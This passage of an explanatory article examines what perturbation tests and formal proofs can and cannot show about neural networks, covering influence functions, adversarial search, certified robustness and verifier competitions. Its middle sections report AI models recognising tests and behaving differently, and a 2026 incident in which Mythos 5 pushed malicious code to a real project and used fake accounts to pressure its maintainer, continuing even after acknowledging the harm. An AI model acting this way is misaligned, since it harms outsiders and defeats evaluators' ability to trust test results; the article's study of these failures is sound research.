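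Most of the influential sentences were indirect evidence, meaning they didn't contain the construction being tested. Sentences that did contain it made up at most 34% of the top 60,000 for one point of grammar, and less than 19% for the other 14. The indirect sentences often shared part of the construction. For the pair about Carla and Samuel, one influential sentence was "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him", which also has a pronoun inside a clause that begins with "that".

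### Do influential examples have the right property?

*Under the Influence* tested whether influence functions could find training sentences already known to have taught a model something. The study split the training data into sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or two names linked by a fact, and sentences without it. It trained one model on all the data and another on only the sentences without the property. For each test item that only the first model got right, it then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential had the property.

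In most of the comparisons, sentences with the property had more influence on average than those without it. But the ten most influential sentences often included many without the property. The table gives the best result from three estimation methods for models trained on about 5 billion tokens.

| Property | Share of the top ten that had it |
|---|---|
| "There are few…" and similar constructions | up to 86% |
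| Certain word orders in questions | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative | up to 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | up to 30% |
| Facts, general texts | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

A simple search for matching words did far better for "himself" and "herself", at 100%, but it did worse than the best influence method on most of the other properties.

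Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the connection was often weaker. With K-FAC, 66% of the top-ten sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame these on a step that puts all gradients on the same scale, which gives extra weight to a name in a very short text.

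The method is not necessarily wrong when it gives a high rank to a sentence without the property, since Dai and colleagues showed that removing indirect evidence can do real harm. But a high rank does not show that a text contains the fact or construction in question. The results for facts also rest on few cases, since only 52 facts from the general texts and 261 from Wikipedia met the researchers' conditions. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. The researchers trained each model only once, so variation between runs could have affected the rankings.

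### Redundant examples

When several training examples carry the same information, removing any one of them can have almost no effect, even if the network depends entirely on having at least one. The same problem arises when only the cat's face is covered and its tail is still visible. Suppose a network answers a question correctly 90% of the time if its training data contained at least one copy of a certain text, and 10% otherwise. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for different numbers of copies.

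| Copies | Remove one from the full data | Remove one from random 70% subsets | Remove all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 24 | 80 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | less than 0.01 | 80 |

Feldman and Zhang's random subsets help detect memorisation when a text has two copies, because the other copy is missing 30% of the time. With ten copies, the subsets hardly help. A low memorisation score is therefore no evidence that a network has not stored a text. A benchmark problem that appears all over the internet may have a score near zero because so many copies remain in the training data.

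Adding up individual influence estimates doesn't solve the problem either. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. The estimated effects on the mean of removing 3 and 10 are +0.25 and −1.5, which add up to −1.25. Removing both actually lowers the mean to 1.5, a change of −2.5, which is twice the estimate. In neural networks, Bae and colleagues found that the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) instead defines a response for the whole group, in which all its examples change weight at once.

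The experimenter still has to choose which examples to remove together. Three million sentences form about 4.5 trillion pairs, and far more groups of three or more, so nobody can test them all. Dai and colleagues chose their 60,000 sentences by individual scores, and they acknowledge that such scores may miss sentences whose effect appears only when a whole group is removed.

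## What does a passed perturbation test leave unchecked?

Experimenters cannot remove every possible group of training examples, and they cannot try every change to an input either. Even a small picture of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, as Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees*. A tester therefore tries some changes, finds no failure, and may conclude that there is none to find. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

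1. No change in the sample altered the network's answer.
2. Changes of this kind rarely alter it.
3. No permitted change alters it.
4. The network ignores only what it should ignore.
5. It will behave the same way in use.

A clean test supports the second statement, within limits. None of the last three follows from the one before it.

### How much n passes show

Suppose that each trial is an independent random draw and that the network fails with probability p. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

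p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 passes, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 3,000 passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

A failure rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials.

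The bound also holds only for what the tester sampled. Testing 3,000 noisy copies of one photograph supports a conclusion about that photograph. To support a conclusion about photographs from the same source, with that kind of noise, the tester could use one noisy copy of each of 3,000 photographs. Thirty copies of each of 100 photographs provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, for the same reason that 50 variants of each of 100 maths problems provided less evidence than 5,000 problems.

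Some researchers tolerate some failures, counting an input as robust if at most a small share of its neighbours, say 0.1%, change the answer. Mu and Lim note that no finite sample can verify even this. Sampling can only show that the share is *probably* below 0.1%, so the result allows for both a small share of failures and a small chance that the true share is higher.

### Why random noise misses the worst case

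Going from "rarely" to "never" is harder than it looks. Every weight in the first section's example was +1 or −1, but the gap between harmful and random changes exists whatever the weights are. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d input numbers. Define the length of a list of numbers as the square root of the sum of their squares, and let ‖w‖ be the length of the list of weights. The worst change of length r points directly against the weights and lowers the score by r‖w‖.

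To find the effect of random noise, choose axes so that the first one lies along the weights. Only the part of the noise along that axis affects the score. The squared parts along all d axes add up to r², and the noise favours no axis, so each squared part averages r²/d. The typical effect on the score is therefore r‖w‖/√d, and

worst effect / typical effect = √d.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the worst direction has about 388 times the typical effect of noise.

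Suppose the network's answer changes only when the score falls by five times the noise's typical effect. In so many dimensions, the effects of noise follow a bell curve almost exactly, so about one noisy image in 3.5 million gets a different answer. A test of 3,000 noisy images would find no changed answers more than 99.9% of the time. Yet a change in the worst direction can alter the answer with only 5/388 of the noise's length, or about 1.3%.

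The exact ratio holds only for weighted sums, but random and worst-case results can differ even when the perturbation has few dimensions. DINOv2 returned the same match after 84.8% of random one-pixel shifts, but only 62.4% of images kept their match under every such shift.

### Why a failed search proves little

A tester who worries about worst cases can search directly for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify what it had classified correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to them in 2013 by altering photographs in ways people could not see. Mu and Lim give the example of a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads as a speed limit sign.

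A typical search program works as follows:

1. Calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value.
2. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than the limit allows.
4. Repeat until the answer changes or the program runs out of steps.

If the search finds an adversarial example, the network is not robust at that input. If it runs out of steps first, Mu and Lim write, "we gain no information" about whether one exists. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those 950. Its worst-case robustness is then at most 55%. A better attack could lower that figure, and only a certificate can establish a lower bound.

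A search for adversarial examples can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes none of a network's answers, so its adversarial examples stay exactly the same. But an image with logits of 2 and 0 now has logits of 2,000 and 0, and the probability of the wrong class is e^−2000, which a computer rounds to zero. The computed loss and its derivatives are then zero too, so a search that follows the derivatives never moves from the starting image.

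Training can have a similar effect. Developers often train a network on inputs generated by one attack, and the network may then resist that attack better than others. Mu and Lim warn that ranking networks by how well they resist an attack may therefore not reflect their true robustness.

If a search breaks nearly every comparable network but fails on one, that is some reason to think that network is different, so saying that a failed search gives "no information" is perhaps a little strong. But nobody can turn this into a bound like 3/n, because the inputs a search visits are not random draws from any distribution.

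### When the answer should have changed

A network whose answer no small change can alter may still be wrong, because some small changes should alter the answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was certified, for 87% of the test images, to keep giving the original image's correct class if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The researchers then made changes within that limit to turn one digit into another. For each digit, a program found the closest image of a different class, after a slight shift or rotation, and used it as a guide. The researchers also made some changes by hand. People labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

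| Altered images, limit 0.4 | People saw a new digit | Network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the program | 37% | 60% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The certificate was valid throughout, since the network kept its answers as guaranteed, but the correct answer changed for the 88% of images that had become different digits. A network that keeps its original answers can be right about only the remaining 12% or so.

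If each pixel could change by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), anyone could turn every black-and-white digit into the same uniform grey. A network that was robust on all of them would therefore have to give every digit the same answer.

A smaller limit doesn't remove the difficulty, because pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. If the limit is below the smallest change that creates a new digit, the network may still respond to larger changes that leave the digit the same. A limit above that point requires the network to ignore at least one change that creates a new digit.

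Under a better measure of distance, an image would always be closer to others of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Their experiments used only handwritten digits, the one vision task on which networks had become robust to more than tiny changes by 2020. They argue that the same trade-off will affect photographs once networks become equally robust on them.

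### Different inputs, same internal values

Small changes reveal only a network's invariances close to real examples. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for invariances much further away. They recorded the values that a natural image produced at one stage of a network. Then, keeping the network's parameters fixed, they used a program to adjust an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same values at that stage. They call the result a model metamer.

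If two inputs produce the same values at one stage of a network that passes information only forward, they also produce the same values at every later stage. The network therefore gives the metamer the same class as the original image. The researchers checked that it did, and they also required the metamer's values to match the original's far more closely than those of randomly chosen pairs of images match each other.

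People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could often recognise metamers made from early stages, but for late stages their accuracy fell close to chance for all ten vision networks, including five trained on larger datasets. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words showed the same pattern.

Some changes to the networks' training or design made their metamers easier to recognise, but in every network the metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images. How well people recognised a network's metamers was not linked to how vulnerable the network was to adversarial examples, so a test for one problem cannot replace a test for the other. Metamers that people found hard to recognise tended to be hard for other networks too, which suggests that many of a network's invariances are peculiar to it and not required by the task.

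Metamers are weak evidence that a classifier will fail on ordinary photographs, because a camera rarely produces such images. They are also unfamiliar to the network, as are photographs with grey squares over them. They are much stronger evidence against the claim that a network recognises a dog by the features people use. A network that uses different features could pass any number of noise and rotation tests without anyone noticing the difference.

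### Behaviour that depends on a rare condition

Some failures occur only under a condition that the tester never creates. Suppose a language model gives dangerous advice whenever a conversation has a certain feature, which appears in one conversation in 10,000. A test with 3,000 random conversations has a 74% chance of including none of these. The 3/n bound of 0.1% would still be correct, since the actual failure rate is 0.01%. But a service with a million conversations a day would give dangerous advice in about 100 of them.

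Small changes to the test conversations would not help much, because a paraphrase of an ordinary request is usually another ordinary request. The tester has to think of the condition or find it by chance.

Conditions that combine several features are even harder to find. Model C, from the first section, failed only when the colour and the background both changed. If 20 features can each be present or absent, changing them one at a time takes 20 tests, and changing them two at a time takes another 190. A failure that requires three particular changes together would not appear in any of these 210 tests. Testing every set of three takes 1,140 more, and testing every combination takes more than a million.

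Random perturbations are very unlikely to find a secret trigger that someone has planted on purpose. The trigger could be, for example, any one of about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour that no practical amount of testing will reveal.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests can miss even a common condition if it holds in use but not during testing. Language models can often tell from a prompt that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Testers would like a model to behave the same way whether or not it takes the situation for a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property "evaluation invariance".

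A made-up example shows how large the error can be. A model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Its failure rate in testing is

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%.

In use, the network mistakes only 1% of situations for tests, and its failure rate is 9.9%. More tests of the same kind would measure the 1% more precisely but wouldn't help estimate the 9.9%.

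The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research. It saw neither model attempt this unprompted. UK AISI calls the finding encouraging but "not sufficient to conclude" that models will never do so, because the models may have recognised the test and behaved differently, and because it tried only a limited number of scenarios.

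### Replays of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In ten of 122 runs across several models, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The test ran with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

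In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. The attack might therefore have resulted from a factual mistake, in which case correcting the mistake should stop it.

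Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with a perturbation experiment. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its growing record of the work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then

1. replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones;
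2. made between 0 and 16 further edits, each clarifying that the maintainer was real, had no link to the exercise or was out of bounds;
3. let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program with no internet access made up realistic responses to its commands;
4. separately gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer.

The experiment had 25 runs at each of nine levels, from 0 edits to 16. A run counted as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

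| Summary given to Mythos 5 | What it did |
|---|---|
| 16 edits | continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs |
| 16 edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs |

The edits changed the model's answers to direct questions. With about four edits, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often as before.

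The sampling bound also applies in this direction. If the model stopped in more than about 11% of such runs, attacks in all 25 would have been unlikely. The 3-in-25 result is less precise and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The replays are good evidence that a lack of information does not explain the attack, since the model had the information and answered correctly when asked. The replays do not show that the model attacked while treating the maintainer as real, because its reasoning sometimes described the maintainer as simulated even with all the edits in place. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common argument was based on a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant,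 but many human programmers also use such files.

The drop to 3 in 25 suggests that a direct prohibition had far more effect than facts that imply it. One of the 16 edits already placed the maintainer outside the authorised targets, so the extra section added little except the order not to attack and to undo earlier attacks. But that section was always combined with the other edits, so its effect alone is unknown.

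All these runs also started from the same point in one incident, after the model had already made several moves against the maintainer. They sample ways that incident might have continued, and a model that had not yet begun an attack might respond differently to the same facts.

Mythos 5 was not the only model whose answers didn't match its actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people, so a tester who relied on questions alone could have passed all six. The size of the mismatch depended on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

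### Fewer attacks, more recognition

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model stuck on a cybersecurity challenge could attack an outsider. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code and, when they didn't, the main reason found in their written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
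|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |

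GPT-5.5 had no failures in 500 runs, which would normally put its failure rate below 0.6%. But the 500 runs were 100 scenarios repeated five times each. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 100 independent trials and the bound would be 3%. A bigger worry is that, as the last column shows, GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because of obstacles, so its failure rate could be higher wherever an attack is easier.

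Anthropic's newer models, including Opus 5.5, attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they keep to what their developers and users intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. The improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests training may have contributed, while UK AISI says it cannot rule out recognition.

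Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no one to be hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the responses to its commands as fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence, because models also describe real situations as simulated. Mythos 5 did so in the original incident, and OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of the traffic from its staff's use of a model.

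Developers have begun to measure whether models recognize tests, but they know much less about how this recognition affects behavior. Anthropic examines its models' internal values for signs that a model treats a situation as a test and that this shapes a concrete choice. According to cheema, it found such signs in 32% of test transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the choices.

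An experimenter would need another perturbation test to find out whether signs of a test affect a model's behavior. This one would change only those signs and compare what the model does. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not is a poor substitute, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also differ in how easy or tempting the attack is.

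## What can formal proof add?

A proof can cover every change in a stated set, including changes that testers and searches would miss. It can therefore put a lower bound on worst-case robustness, which testing cannot do. But someone must first define the set mathematically, and most proofs cover changes to just one input.

### Local robustness

Suppose a network classifies an image x* as a dog. For any image x, let m(x) be the "dog" logit minus the highest other logit, so that the answer is "dog" whenever m(x) is positive. The network is locally robust at x* if

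m(x) > 0 for every x within distance ε of x*.

Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel value. With a limit of ε = 2/255, for example, every value may change by up to two of the 255 steps between black and white.

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs, and it can return "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if it is right whenever it returns "robust", and complete if it returns "robust" whenever that is true. An adversarial search that returned "robust" whenever it failed to find an adversarial example would be complete but not sound.

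### Complete solvers

A network's logits are easy to check within one linear region, where no ReLU unit switches on or off. Checking every region is hard because n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of the patterns. It gives every unit a provisional value, even if some values break the ReLU rule, and repairs the errors one at a time. If a unit keeps needing repair, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.

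They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs now solve all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark within 116 seconds each. The property was false in 47 of those problems.

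In the worst case, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, the number of cases that Reluplex examines can still grow exponentially. Katz and colleagues also showed why a fast method for every network is unlikely to exist. They started from 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check this clause:

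1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network that adds up the results for n clauses can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Extra units rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that could quickly decide whether any network can reach a given output would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method. This limit applies to the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify than networks built from puzzles.

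### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is faster because it calculates a range for each unit instead of checking every case. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, starts with the range of each input and works out the lowest and highest values each step could produce. The network is robust if the final range for m(x) lies above zero, but it may still be robust if it doesn't, because the calculated range can be wider than the true one.

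For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. But interval arithmetic gives each ReLU a range from 0 to 1 and treats the two as if they could vary separately, so it returns a range from −1 to 1 for the difference.

Most of the best verifiers use linear bounds, which track how each value depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least x/2 and at most (x + 1)/2. The difference between two ReLUs of the same x is therefore at least x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −0.5 and, by the same argument, at most 0.5. Splitting the problem at x = 0 gives the exact answer, 0, because both ReLUs equal 0 on one side and x on the other.

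| Method | Range for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Linear bounds, split at x = 0 | exactly 0 |

Alternating between bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The program sets aside the pieces it has proved and splits the others again. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a version of this method that does not choose which pieces to work on first.

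The ranges can become loose even in tiny networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and four ReLU units. The network's true output range is −33 to about 18.9, but interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32, so it cannot prove the true claim that the output stays above −40.

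Training can make a network easier to analyse, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that this has limits. They consider three points on a line with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify all three regions correctly, right up to the boundaries between them. But for every ReLU network, whatever its shape, there is some interval short of the boundaries where interval arithmetic cannot prove that the classification is correct.

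For networks with one hidden layer, the limit applies even when there are gaps between the regions. If neighbouring points are 2 apart and their labels alternate, interval arithmetic can't prove robustness within a distance α of each point when there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounding 2/α up). For α = 0.5, that is nine points. These theorems do not cover linear bounds or splitting. Mirman and colleagues also cite an earlier positive result, which showed that networks that are easy to analyse with intervals can approximate a wide range of functions. The three-point theorem therefore mainly limits proofs of robustness all the way to a boundary.

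### Lipschitz certificates

Another kind of certificate needs only the margin m(x*) and a limit on how fast the margin can change. If the margin changes at most L times as fast as the input, where L is a Lipschitz constant, no change shorter than

m(x*) / L

can alter the answer. With a "dog" logit of 5, a next-highest logit of 2 and L = 10, the answer is safe against every change of length less than 0.3. The Jacobian norm at x* would not be enough, because the slope may be steeper a short distance away.

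This certificate takes little computation but depends on a good value for L. Multiplying the layers' maximum stretching factors gives a valid limit on L, but for the ten tent-shaped functions described earlier, the certified distance would be 1,024 times too small. Developers can train networks to have a small L, but a tight limit can reduce accuracy, as it did in language modelling.

### Randomised smoothing

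Randomised smoothing turns an existing network into a new classifier. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many noisy copies, runs the original network on each and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the original network would give the top class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above 50%. Then no change to the image shorter than

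σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.16.

Changing the image moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, all the copies with a different answer lie beyond a flat boundary, and the image moves straight towards that boundary. With p = 0.99, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, or about 1.16 (2.33 × 0.5). Until the centre reaches the boundary, more than half of the copies keep the original answer.

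Nobody can run the network on every noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. If 300 random copies all get the same answer, the sampling bound from the last section puts p at 99% or more, with 95% confidence. The radius of 1.16 then holds with the same confidence. Ten times as many copies, all with the same answer, would raise the lower bound on p to 99.9% but the radius only to about 1.55.

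The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, whose answer might still change after a tiny edit. Testing with random noise is enough because the vote depends only on how the network responds to noise. The radius is small compared with the noise. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, enough to hide much of the picture, so the vote is usually less accurate than the original network on clean images.

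### What verifiers can now prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers try to solve the same problems on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 3,373 problems across 24 regular benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

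The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
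| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition. Some of its 18 properties allow changes to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers were harder to verify although they have fewer than 80,000 parameters, so whether a proof is feasible depends on more than size. But the percentages are hard to compare, because the makers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks had removed problems that a simple method could prove. The team behind α,β-CROWN also helped propose at least seven of the 24 benchmarks.

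Another benchmark uses six networks that researchers had trained to be easy to certify. The table shows two of them, trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

| | Standard width | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Correct and proved robust | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Ran out of time | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| Possible worst-case robustness | 66.0–72.6% | 60.3–74.6% |

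The upper limit in the last row counts the unsolved images as well as the proved ones. The ranges overlap, so it is unknown which network is more robust, even though the first has the better certified score. With ε = 8/255, the best certified score was 35.5%, and that network's ordinary accuracy was only 57.2%.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate gave 955, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

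Some mistakes may have gone unnoticed. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The rules penalise a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's makers had already excluded images on which a strong attack succeeded. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition results can't confirm this. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

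### Language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a method on two language models, BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). For GPT-2, the goal is to show that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model change slightly. For changes of up to ε = 0.002, the method succeeded on 20 of 50 samples.

These results are not strict proofs. The bounds were sometimes too narrow, so the researchers widened them by a safety factor. Some errors remained with a factor of 1.5, but a factor of 2 left none in 450 test cases on the two models. Those cases came from 150 samples, so by the sampling bound the method could be wrong for up to about 2% of inputs. The true limit may be higher, because the researchers apparently chose the factor using the same cases and their attacks may have missed some errors.

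GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Ladner and colleagues cite newer work on verifying large GPT models, called ZonoGPT, so the GPT-2 work may not be the largest attempt.

### What a proof leaves open

A local proof covers one input and one set of changes, and the set can be very small. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network's answer must stay the same when a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved this in 93 of 100 cases, but a robot's camera shakes far more than that. Each new photograph also needs its own proof. If a verifier can certify 66% of test images, it can probably certify about 66% of new images from the same source, but it must be run again to find out which ones.

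Even within the set, a provably robust answer can be wrong, as it was for the certified digit classifier in the last section. Some of the ACAS Xu properties avoid this problem because they set limits on the correct output over a whole region of inputs. The system picks the advice with the lowest score, and one property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value whenever the other aircraft is at least about 56,000 feet away and much slower. Engineers can write such rules because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning, but nobody has a comparable formula for which arrays of pixels show a dog.

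Text is harder still, since "same meaning" has no agreed formal definition. The makers of the sentence-classifier benchmark used a substitute:

1. Take a sentence, such as a medical question to a chatbot, and make variants by changing characters, replacing words or having a language model rephrase it.
2. Use another network to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all of these lists.
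4. Ask the verifier to prove that the classifier gives the required answer everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes, but a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces. Conversely, a new paraphrase can fall outside a box that the verifier has proved safe. The proof also covers only the small classifier, and not the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

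One could instead list the permitted synonyms for each word. Ten words with five options each give about 9.8 million sentences, and a proof could cover them all. But someone would still have to decide which substitutions preserve the meaning. "Large" can replace "big" in "a big house" but not in "my big sister".

### The network on paper and the network in use

Verifiers usually analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, while real computers round. In double precision, a common number format, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, because the format cannot store the last digit of 2⁵³ + 1. Changing the order to (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. When a computer does many additions in parallel, their order can vary from one run to the next.

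Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks for which every verifier they tested gave wrong results. In a simplified version, let t be the sum above, and add 100 × (1 − t) to the "cat" logit. In exact arithmetic t is 1, so this adds nothing. But on a computer that adds in the first order, t is 0, so the logit rises by 100 and practically every image is classified as a cat. A verifier using interval arithmetic would detect the problem if it added in the same order, because it rounds outwards and would find that t lies between 0 and 2. If it added in the other order, it would get exactly 1 and could certify a network that fails in use.

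This attack requires a dishonest developer who knows something about the computer the network will run on. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mostly where m(x) is close to zero. A verifier could allow for rounding by proving that m(x) stays above some safety margin, but the proof would apply to the deployed network only if that margin exceeded the largest possible rounding error. Szász and colleagues mention a possible solution, fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within a known limit.

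The competition's organisers had the same difficulty when they checked counterexamples. They ran every network with one fixed version of the software, and they acknowledge that borderline cases may give different results on other setups.

### Probabilistic and global guarantees

When an exact proof takes too long, researchers can accept a small chance of error. Marzari and colleagues estimate each unit's range by running the network on random points from the permitted set, then use these narrower ranges to calculate linear bounds. With a stated confidence of at least 99%, they certified values of ε up to 3.62 times as large as those exact methods could certify.

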